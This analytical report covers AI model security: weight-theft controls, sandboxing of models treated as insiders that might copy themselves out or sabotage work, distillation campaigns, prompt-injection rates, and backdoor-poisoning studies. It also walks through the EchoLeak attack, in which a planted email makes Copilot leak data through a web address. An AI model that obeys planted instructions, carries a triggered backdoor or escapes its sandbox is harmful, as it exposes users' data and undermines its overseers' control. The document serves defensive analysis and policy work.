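A thief who copied the weights at 1 megabit per second, a tenth of the limit in the example, might never set off an alarm, but the theft would take 93 days. Open models trailed closed ones by the same amount of time on one general index in early December 2026, so a thief who started on the day of a model's release would finish at about the time an equally good open model became freely available. He would still gain something if he started while the provider was testing the model, or if he mainly wanted the model's hacking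 ability, where open models are further behind.

A traffic limit doesn't protect against stolen hardware. Someone who takes ten minutes to carry a 1-terabyte drive holding the weights out of the building has moved them at about 13 gigabits per second. The provider depends on encryption and on guards at the door to protect the weights from this kind of theft.

Anthropic had introduced such limits by May 2025 and called them "preliminary". It described them as more unusual and experimental than the rest of its more than 100 new controls. It did not publish the limits, but it expected them to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected, which suggests that they were not yet that low. Setting the limits had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic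 also saw the limits as preparation for a time when it might have to keep weights on a network with no outside connection.

### People, agents and training data

Appendix 4.4 covers insider threats, starting with background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to the weights or to the systems that control this access. A check can turn up a criminal record or a false CV, but it can't predict how an honest employee will respond when a foreign agency approaches her two years later. Checks also delay new hires, which mostly affects the teams waiting for them. If a check misses a threat, the company may not notice for a long time, because an insider uses access that the company granted. The first sign may be a report from a co-worker, so the Code also requires training on how to recognise and report insider threats.

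Appendix 4.4 also counts AI systems as insiders, which Measure 6.1 leaves unclear. It requires protection against models that copy themselves out of the provider's systems or sabotage the provider's work. The default protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. A coding agent inside a sandbox can write and run programs but cannot reach the stored weights or the open internet.

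Sandboxes slow down research that relies on agents, because an agent may be unable to download a software library or query an internal database until someone opens a path for it. Each new path also weakens the sandbox. A blocked connection in the logs is a warning that the agent tried to reach something it shouldn't. If the agent's commands have run on a machine outside the sandbox, the sandbox has already failed.

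The default control against sabotage is to check training data for signs of tampering. A provider that takes a fingerprint of each data set when collecting it can later tell whether an employee has edited the stored copy. Fingerprints don't help with text that an attacker planted on the web before the provider collected it. To find that text, the provider has to search for suspicious patterns, such as the same odd phrase on thousands of unrelated pages, and each search delays the next batch of data. If the search misses something, the provider may not find out until someone uses the planted trigger after release.

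### What ordinary standards already cover

Many of these controls would be familiar to a bank's security staff. They appear in ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. In 2025, Anthropic was certified under ISO/IEC 27001, drew on NIST SP 800-53, and described many of its security measures as ordinary good practice.

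| Control | In the ordinary standards | What changes for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Secure logins, updates, email filters, rules on portable drives | Yes | Little |
| Register of copies | An inventory of equipment and information | An entry for every copy of the model, including training snapshots |
| Encryption in storage and transit | Yes | Little |
| Confidential computing | Not as a routine requirement | Decrypted weights sit in memory, often on rented machines, as long as the model runs |
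| Limits on outgoing traffic | General controls against data leaks | The provider sets the limit from the size of the weights |
| Approval by a second person | In the NIST catalogue, for selected actions | Applies to direct access to the weights |
| Background checks and staff training | Yes | Little |
| Sandboxes | For untrusted software | The untrusted software is the provider's own model |
| Checks on training data | General checks that nobody has altered data | Has to catch text that was malicious before collection |

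An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is therefore only modest evidence that a provider's weights are safe. The standard lets an organisation choose its controls based on its own risk assessment, so a provider could be certified without any limit on outgoing traffic. A reviewer could take the certificate as reasonable evidence for the rows marked "little" and spend most of their time on the others.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

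Even if all these controls worked perfectly, a rival could still copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers through ordinary accounts and training another model on them. AI companies call this kind of model extraction distillation. They routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but object when others do it without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. If each exchange contained 8 kilobytes of text, 16 million exchanges would total 128 gigabytes, which could have left as normal traffic under the 10-megabit-per-second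 limit in about 28 hours.

Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their patterns. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised requests and shared payment methods, and technical data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Banning accounts had limited effect because the companies bought access from resellers who replaced each banned account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with those of unrelated customers.

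The reported number of exchanges grew during the year. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse it had disrupted since December 2025. By then, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That figure may include the earlier 29 million.

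The methods had also become harder to block. According to ClawBeat, some labs secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, and some bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, singles out these purchases as hard to stop. A company that only buys transcripts never has to contact the provider.

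The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and described distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy. At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

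The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that the whole industry uses distillation and that the allegations are meant to hold China back. His first point is true but doesn't address the fake accounts. The evidence of large-scale extraction seems strong, but how much it improved the resulting models is much less certain.

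OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts since July 2026 to make the company's models reveal the private reasoning they write before they answer. The attackers did not break any encryption or get into a database, so none of the controls in Appendix 4.2 would have stopped them. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

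In November, OpenAI reported that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra in its internal tests, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). At the lower rate, a million attempts would still produce 2,000 successes. OpenAI now checks for leaked reasoning in what its models send to outside tools. If a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI also drops the reasoning that followed it, so the user cannot ask the model to explain that reasoning under a new pretext.

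Hiding a model's reasoning makes extraction less useful but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI found that student models learned coding and defensive security tasks better from exact reasoning than from summaries, but a rival can still train on summaries and final answers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it, because it is often the first sign that an agent has gone off course. Hiding it could therefore make customers' agents harder to supervise.

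The US agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected extractors. Altered answers would make the stolen data worse, but a provider that suspects the wrong account would secretly give a paying customer bad answers. This could happen often when resellers mix extractors' traffic with that of legitimate customers.

It is unclear how much of this the Code requires. Commitment 6 covers "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Opening a fake account to get around a ban is arguably unauthorised access, and copying a model's abilities is arguably theft. But Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 are about protecting the weights, and even the limit on output is meant to reduce the risk of their theft, so a provider could meet all 18 objectives without looking for extraction.

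Extraction can also weaken a provider's duty to protect its model's weights. The US agencies say that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best open model in early December 2026. The Code exempts models that are weaker than an open one, so if a rival extracts enough from a closed model, improves on the result and publishes the weights, the original provider's commitment to protect its own weights could end.

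## Why general security standards fit a many-purpose model poorly

ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST catalogue were written for any organisation that uses computers, and they contain many of the controls a provider needs for its weights and servers. An engineer who follows such a standard works out what a system is for, looks for its weaknesses, fixes them and checks that the fixes hold. This process works well for protecting a file of weights but much less well for the model's behaviour, because a foundation model has no single purpose and engineers can rarely find its weaknesses and fix them permanently.

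### The same flaw in three products

Security standards usually match protection to the harm a failure would cause, which depends on what the system does. Suppose three companies build on the same model, which has one flaw. One time in 100, it follows an instruction planted in text it reads.

One company sells an advertising tool that reads a customer's web page and drafts slogans, which an employee checks before publication. A successful attack produces a strange slogan, and the employee deletes it. Another sells an assistant that can read and send email, so a successful attack can send the user's invoices to a stranger. The third sells a triage system that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and ranks the patients by urgency. A planted instruction could move one patient to the front of the queue and leave someone with a heart attack waiting.

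Each company can work out the success rate it needs:

required rate = successful attacks it can tolerate per year / attempts per year

With invented numbers, and 1,000 attempts a year against each product:

| Product | Successful attacks a year at 1 in 100 | What the company could tolerate | Required rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising tool | 10 | 100 a year | 1 in 10 |
| Email assistant | 10 | One every 10 years | 1 in 10,000 |
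| Hospital triage | 10 | One every 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The model's resistance to planted instructions is ten times better than the advertising tool needs, 100 times too weak for the email assistant and 10,000 times too weak for the hospital. Nobody can tell whether that resistance is "appropriate" without knowing the product and how it is designed. If the email assistant had to ask the user before writing to a new address, successful attacks would do less harm, and the company could tolerate more of them.

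Many uses alone don't cause this problem. Encryption software also runs in both advertising tools and hospitals without needing a separate grade for each. Strong encryption requires hardly more resources than weak encryption, so a standard can require encryption strong enough for the most demanding user. A model provider can't do the same for planted instructions, because no known method reliably reduces the rate at which they succeed to one in a million.

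The argument also doesn't apply to theft. The harm from stolen weights depends on what the model can do, regardless of which products the provider intended, so the provider can set one Security Goal for the weights and keep to it.

### Attacks that succeed some of the time

An auditor can usually check an ordinary control with a yes or no: the server has the latest update, or it doesn't. Resistance to prompt injection is a rate, and what a rate means depends on how often attackers try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

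1 − (1 − p)^n

If each email has a one in 100 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 63%, the same as for a hundred attempts by the state attacking an SL4 system. But each of the state's operations could cost up to $10 million, while sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing.

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
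| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones often aren't. A model might always obey 1% of phrasings and never obey the rest. An attacker who picked one phrasing at random and sent it 100 times would then have a 1% chance of success, while one who tried 100 different phrasings at random would have about a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better still.

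Companies often publish injection rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These rates are hard to use unless the card also gives the number of attempts per test, whether the testers could adapt, and which safeguards were on. Large improvements can also look better than they are. OpenAI reduced the success rate of attempts to extract private reasoning to 0.2%, but at that rate an attacker would still have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and an 86% chance in 1,000.

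Ordinary security also deals with attacks that succeed some of the time. A four-digit bank PIN can be guessed within 10,000 tries, so the bank blocks the card after three. Standards for fingerprint readers limit how often a reader may accept a stranger's finger. A standard for AI could also set a maximum success rate for attacks, but limiting the number of tries is harder. An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers, and an attacker can write from a new address each time.

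David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the rate may never reach zero. The NCSC published the post in December 2025.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a command into a box on a web page, such as the one for a surname, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query, which passes the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no comparable separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and any outside text as one sequence and predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for interview, which the recruitment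 firm would have to worry about.

Training a model to favour its developer's instructions, or marking which text is data, makes attacks harder but doesn't create the missing boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code outside the model. For example, a model that reads text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

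This advice is sound, but following it strictly would make the model less useful. It would stop the email assistant from sending anything on the user's behalf while it reads a stranger's message, which is much of what the customer paid for it to do. The hospital might have to let the model summarise symptoms but leave the ranking to a nurse.

### Flaws without a patch

A programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software by changing the faulty lines, testing the result and sending out an update. A flaw in a model's behaviour, such as one introduced by data poisoning, comes from the combined effect of billions of weights rather than from particular lines of code, and the people who trained the model may not know what caused it.

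Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. That would protect large models, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

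Researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular trigger phrase. The researchers ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

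The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Under the old assumption, poisoning the largest model would have taken 0.1% of its data, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

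Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught an existing model to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Companies like the medical-software maker therefore can't rely on a large clean data set to dilute a few bad records.

The study has important limits. A back door that produces gibberish is easy to teach and notice, and a more useful one might need more documents. The largest model was small by current standards. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether an outsider could get them there. They also didn't test whether the back door would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar back door.

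*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text posted in public comment sections would end up in a training set. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of sampled web pages. When the researchers simulated planting comments there, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality pages. Multiplied together, these rates give 0.13%, so placing 250 comments would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated posting. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the earlier study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might well be too few.

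The other study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a back door survives later training. The researchers poisoned the initial training data of three models, then trained each one on clean data to work as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The back door made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the more effective of two kinds of trigger worked on 92.7% of test requests for the largest model (4 billion parameters) and 13.1% for the smallest. The other kind worked on 10.5% and 2.1%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a provider that ran only those tests would not have noticed the back door.

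In these percentages, a request counts as a success if any of 32 tries triggered the back door, because an attacker can usually try many times and needs to succeed only once. If every request were equally vulnerable, 10.5% over 32 tries would mean about one success in 290 tries. The main experiments also used about 240 times as much poisoned data as the 250 documents contained. When Hu and colleagues cut the amount to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in those documents, the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked.

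The two studies found opposite effects of model size. In the agent study, larger models kept more of the back door. Graf and colleagues, whose poison made models favour one company over another, found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning, from about 40% in a model with 65 million parameters to under 15% in one with 709 million. The results may differ because learning a preference is different from learning a triggered command. Training length may also matter, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poison changed during training. The agent study trained all its models on the same 100 billion tokens, so its models differed in training per parameter as well as size, with 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and only 25 for the largest. Neither study's result is enough to predict how a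 frontier model would behave.

A provider that discovers a back door has no quick and certain remedy. If it can find the bad documents, it can remove them and retrain from scratch, which would take 10,000 chips about 104 days for the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier. It can instead train the model further on clean data and hope the back door fades, or, if it knows the trigger, block it with an input filter.

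OpenAI's figures on private reasoning show that a company can make an attack far less successful from one model to the next, so "cannot be patched" is too strong as a general description of flaws in behaviour. But the company can't easily prove that a flaw is gone, or be sure that the training that reduced it changed nothing else.

### One flaw in every product

Under a general security standard, each organisation assesses its own risks. Suppose 2,000 companies each have a product that uses the same model, each product faces 100 independent attempted attacks a year, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Each company calculates a 1% annual chance of a successful attack and may reasonably accept it. About 20 of the products will be successfully attacked each year, but no company's risk assessment includes that total.

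In practice, successful attacks would probably be spread less evenly over time, because the products share a model. An attacker who finds a phrasing that works on one can try it on the other 1,999 the same afternoon, so there might be no successful attacks for two years and then hundreds in a week. This is the danger in the homogenisation that Rampášek describes.

A single flaw can affect many unrelated products in conventional software too. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, free software that records what a program does, exposed a huge number of them at once. General standards address such cases with rules on suppliers and inventories of the components inside each product. A model offered through an API has an advantage here, because the provider can change it for every customer in a day, whereas each company using Log4j had to install the update itself.

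That advantage disappears when companies download the weights. The medical-software maker would have to learn that its model was flawed, get a new version and repeat its fine-tuning and tests. The company could use an inventory to check which model it had used, but not whether its fine-tuning had removed the flaw.

### Standards written for AI

Four documents from governments and standards bodies address these problems directly. The first was the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which led to *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, a European body that mostly writes telecommunications standards. In the United States, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt the agency's general catalogue. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for most other European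 standards, drafted *Artificial intelligence* (2026), usually known by its number, prEN 18282, to support Article 15 of the AI Act.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Applies to | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government code | In use since 31 January 2025, voluntary | AI systems | "Proportionate protections" for confidential weights and data |
| ETSI standard, EN 304 223 | European standard since December 2025 | AI models and systems | The same words |
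| NIST overlays | In preparation, with no full public draft | Five kinds of use, including AI development | None yet |
| CEN and CENELEC draft, prEN 18282 | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 | High-risk systems | "Appropriate", with "objective criteria" for judging individual measures |

**The UK code and the ETSI standard.** The British government wrote its code partly as a basis for an international standard. In April 2025, ETSI turned it into a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 more detailed points (ETSI, 2025). The full European standard followed in December, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The European standard keeps most of the British code's wording.

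An auditor could check several of ETSI's provisions with a yes or no. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they hand over, so that customers can tell whether anyone has altered them. They must also record where public training data came from, and ETSI recommends including the address of each page and the time of collection. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can check the records for it, but would still have to decide whether to retrain.

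The provisions on behaviour are much harder to check. Developers must ensure that systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", with no indication of how many attacks they must withstand or how often. Developers could claim compliance whether their email assistant obeys one planted instruction in 100 or one in 10,000. The standard also states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls people apply. Companies that run AI systems may weigh the cost of controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Like comparing cost with expected loss, this can leave out harm to anyone else.

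One provision requires developers to manage the extra risk from functions that a system doesn't need, such as a model's ability to read images in a product that handles only text. This provision suits a single-purpose program better than a foundation model. Nearly everything the model can do, including writing code and discussing symptoms, is unnecessary for the advertising tool. The company can block access to some of these abilities but can't remove them as a programmer would remove an unused feature.

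ETSI does better on flaws that have no patch. Developers must tell the companies running their models about threats they can't resolve, and must have contingency plans for when no update is possible. That at least gives the hospital a chance to learn about the one-in-100 flaw before it relies on the model.

Following the ETSI standard probably doesn't give a company a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards that support the Act, and ETSI's text has no annex linking its provisions to the Act's articles. A company could still use the standard as evidence of good practice.

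NIST plans five overlays, each of which adapts controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system. One is for assistants built on language models, one is for predictive AI, two are for agents working alone or together, and one is for AI developers. The developer overlay is the closest to a model provider's position. According to NIST (2025), it could connect the catalogue's controls to existing guidance on secure development and on preventing misuse of foundation models.

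Progress has been slow. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026. Predictive AI covers systems such as credit scoring rather than chatbots. NIST (2026) planned to use the outline in two later reports. The most visible change since then has been the project's name, which NIST changed in October after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

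The overlays could eventually set measurable levels. Many controls in the catalogue leave a value for the organisation to fill in, such as the number of failed logins before an account locks, and an overlay can set that value for everyone. NIST could use an overlay to set a maximum injection rate for agents that send messages, but it has published no such limit.

The draft European standard prEN 18282 is for high-risk systems, so it can assume that a system has an intended purpose, as the hospital triage system does. This makes the standard easier to write. It bases the appropriate level of protection on that purpose, the setting in which the system operates and foreseeable misuse. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and concentrates on the attacks named in Article 15, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one.

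The draft also clarifies some of the Act's terms. It defines prompt injection as an attack, whether a user types it in or it is hidden in a document, and lists model extraction among the confidentiality attacks. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a system looks up while running, so planting a false page in the hospital's reference library would count as poisoning the system.

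The draft is less certain to produce a measurable level. Its scope clause refers to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves a given goal, but the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for different rates for different uses. Threats specific to generative models get about a page. A provider may also replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" if it justifies the alternative in its documentation. That seems sensible while the techniques are immature, though it makes products harder to compare.

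The timetable is tight. The draft of CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* went out for comment and a vote on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027, according to its catalogue entry. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from DIN, the national standards body. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standard as still under development and its companion on quality management as published.

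To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual final vote if the first vote was positive. Comments from the first round would then go into the next version, so companies might have to use a text with faults the drafters already know about. A published standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Article 15 starts to apply to uses like hiring on 2 December 2027, less than eleven months after the planned publication date.

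Even if all this goes to plan, the standard will apply to AI systems, not models. A company could voluntarily follow it for other AI systems, but it won't define what "adequate" means in Article 55 for the provider of a systemic-risk model.

### The case for the general standards

A security manager with a limited budget might object that the attention to exotic attacks is misplaced, because real intruders mostly use stolen passwords, out-of-date software and careless or dishonest staff, all of which general standards already cover. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes many of these methods. The people who write AI standards largely agree with the objection. The UK government calls its AI code an addendum to its code for ordinary software, and CEN and CENELEC stress that conventional requirements still apply to the computers underneath an AI system.

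General standards also help against the new attacks. The email assistant's flaw is dangerous because the assistant can send any file to anyone. The old rule of giving each program only the permissions it needs would prevent most of the harm, even though the model would be just as easy to fool. Logging is an equally old practice that also helps. David C recommends watching for failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right.

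The objection is therefore right that a provider should secure its logins before spending money on poisoning research. But past breaches are a poor guide to how much the newer attacks will matter. People may never discover that someone poisoned a model, so any count would miss those cases. Prompt injection does little harm until companies let models act on what they read, which many have only recently begun to do. SQL injection followed a similar course. Security researchers described it in the 1990s, but by David C's account attacks peaked only around 2010, after companies had built databases into their websites without protecting them. An early count of breaches would have made it look like a minor problem.

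## Dividing security duties between the model provider and the applications built on it

Suppose an attacker's email contains instructions that make an AI assistant send a company's invoices to a stranger. Three organisations could have prevented this. The model provider could have trained the model to resist such instructions better. The application builder, which put the model into a product, could have made the assistant ask before writing to a new address. The deployer, the company whose staff use the assistant, could have kept its invoices in a folder the assistant can't open. Unless the three agree in advance who does what, each may assume another has dealt with the problem.

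Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum thinks it is hard to draw a single clear line of responsibility for AI and that several parties have to share it (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). She is probably right, but a shared duty is easy to neglect unless one party leads on it.

### Three questions to ask about each threat

A workable division starts from the threat, because the best party to stop a thief is rarely the best party to limit an assistant's permissions. For each threat, ask:

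1. Who can see it, either beforehand or once it happens?
2. Who can reduce the harm most cheaply, counting everyone's costs?
3. Who bears the loss if nobody acts?

The party that can reduce a harm at the lowest cost should take the lead in doing so. If that party can't see the threat, anyone who can see it has a supporting duty to share what they know. If the lead party wouldn't bear the loss, it has little reason to act, so a law or contract must give it one.

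Take the 2,000 products that share a model and together suffer about 20 successful prompt injections a year. With invented costs:

- Total loss, at €200,000 per attack: €4 million a year
- Better training by the provider, which cuts the success rate to a tenth: €1 million a year, saving €3.6 million
- A confirmation step in every product: 2,000 × €3,000 = €6 million a year, more than the whole loss

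The provider's fix is clearly better value, but the provider loses little when an attack succeeds, so it has little financial reason to do the work. No single customer would pay the €1 million either, because the average product's share of the loss is only €2,000 a year. The provider could cover the work by charging customers €500 per product, or a regulator could require the fix.

Suppose one of the 2,000 products handles medical records, and a successful attack on it would cost €20 million. If it faces 100 attempts a year and one in 10,000 succeeds, its expected loss is €200,000 a year. The provider's fix reduces that to €20,000, which is still far more than €3,000, so this builder should add the confirmation step as well.

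*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties by four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Foreseeability corresponds roughly to seeing a threat, and control and capability to being able to fix it. Benefit presumably means that whoever profits should carry more of the burden. It is less useful for choosing who should lead on a threat, because a model provider earns something from every product built on its model and so would lead on almost every threat.

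| Threat | Model provider | Application builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | **Leads:** guards every copy it holds | Guards any copy it has licensed | No duty unless it hosts a copy |
| Poisoned training data | **Leads:** checks the data and records where it came from | Checks its own fine-tuning data and reference documents | Reports odd behaviour |
| Prompt injection | Trains the model to resist and discloses how often attacks succeed | **Leads:** limits what a fooled model can do | Reports suspicious messages and answers |
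| Excessive permissions | Explains how the model behaves when it has tools | **Leads:** gives the product only the access it needs | Restricts which files and accounts the product can reach |
| Leaked user data | Protects the requests it stores, and deletes them promptly | **Leads:** decides what to send, store and display | Limits what staff enter and who can log in |
| Unsafe model update | **Leads:** tests it, gives notice and keeps the old version running for a time | Reruns its own tests before switching | Keeps a way to work without the product |

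Prompt injection is the most debatable entry, because the builder has the lead duty even though the provider had the easiest fix in the example. Training the model to resist these attacks lowers their success rate in every product at once, but no known method lowers it enough for a hospital. The damage from attacks that still succeed depends on what the product can read, change and send, which the builder decides. The provider's supporting duty should still be mandatory, since training takes so little effort per product.

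These are defaults, and one firm can hold several roles. A bank that builds its own agent on a provider's model is both builder and deployer, and takes on both sets of duties.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security worked out how to steal data from it with a single email, and told Microsoft privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack and the fix.

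The email contained instructions disguised as ordinary business text, and the attack worked even if the employee who received it never opened it. When she later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the email along with her own documents and followed the instructions. It put confidential details into a web address, which the application contacted automatically, sending the details to the attacker.

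The EchoLeak flaw exposed much of what Microsoft 365 Copilot could read on an employee's behalf, including emails and internal files. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the flaw also exposed information from the employee's earlier chats. A company that let every employee open every file would therefore have had far more data at risk than one with strict access rules.

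The GCVE (2025) vulnerability database entry lists two severity scores for the flaw on the usual ten-point scale. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both assumed that an attacker could cause a serious loss of confidentiality without a password or any action by the victim. Microsoft also judged that the harm could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data. The scores don't show whether the model or the application was at fault.

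Most of the failure was in the application. The model followed instructions planted in the email, which no provider can yet rule out, and the safeguards that should have contained this weakness were all outside the model. A filter for suspicious incoming text missed the email, a filter for links in Copilot's answers missed the link, and a restriction on which websites the application could contact still let the data out.

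Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, traces this kind of data theft to three features he had already seen combined in a dozen products: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. The builder chooses all three when designing a product, and removing any one prevents the theft. This is good evidence that the builder should take the lead in defending against prompt injection.

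Microsoft started repairs in the spring of 2025 and finished them on its own servers in May, about four months after the researchers' report. Customers didn't have to install anything, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Customers would have borne much of the loss from such an attack, but they couldn't see or fix the flaw themselves.

In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot without the user clicking anything. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft had fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. The earlier repairs seem to have blocked particular routes for sending data out but left Willison's combination in place, presumably because an assistant that couldn't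 read incoming email would be much less useful.

A similar flaw in ChatGPT shows that a deployer may be unable to detect an attack on an agent it doesn't run. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a crafted email could make ChatGPT's research agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send out what it found. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the outgoing request might not have appeared in the user's browser or on the employer's network. In a product like this, only the company running the agent can keep the necessary logs. OpenAI, which was both the model provider and the application builder, fixed the flaw in early August 2025 after a report in June.

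### When the model and the application belong to different firms

Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models, but Microsoft hosted them itself and controlled the filters, the search and the interface, so it could fix EchoLeak without waiting for anyone else. A 30-person firm selling an email assistant built on another company's API is in a weaker position.

The small firm could still make the most important repair by stopping its own product from contacting unknown websites. Only the provider could retrain the model to ignore planted text, and it would have to check that the change didn't disrupt thousands of other products. A small customer has little influence over the timing.

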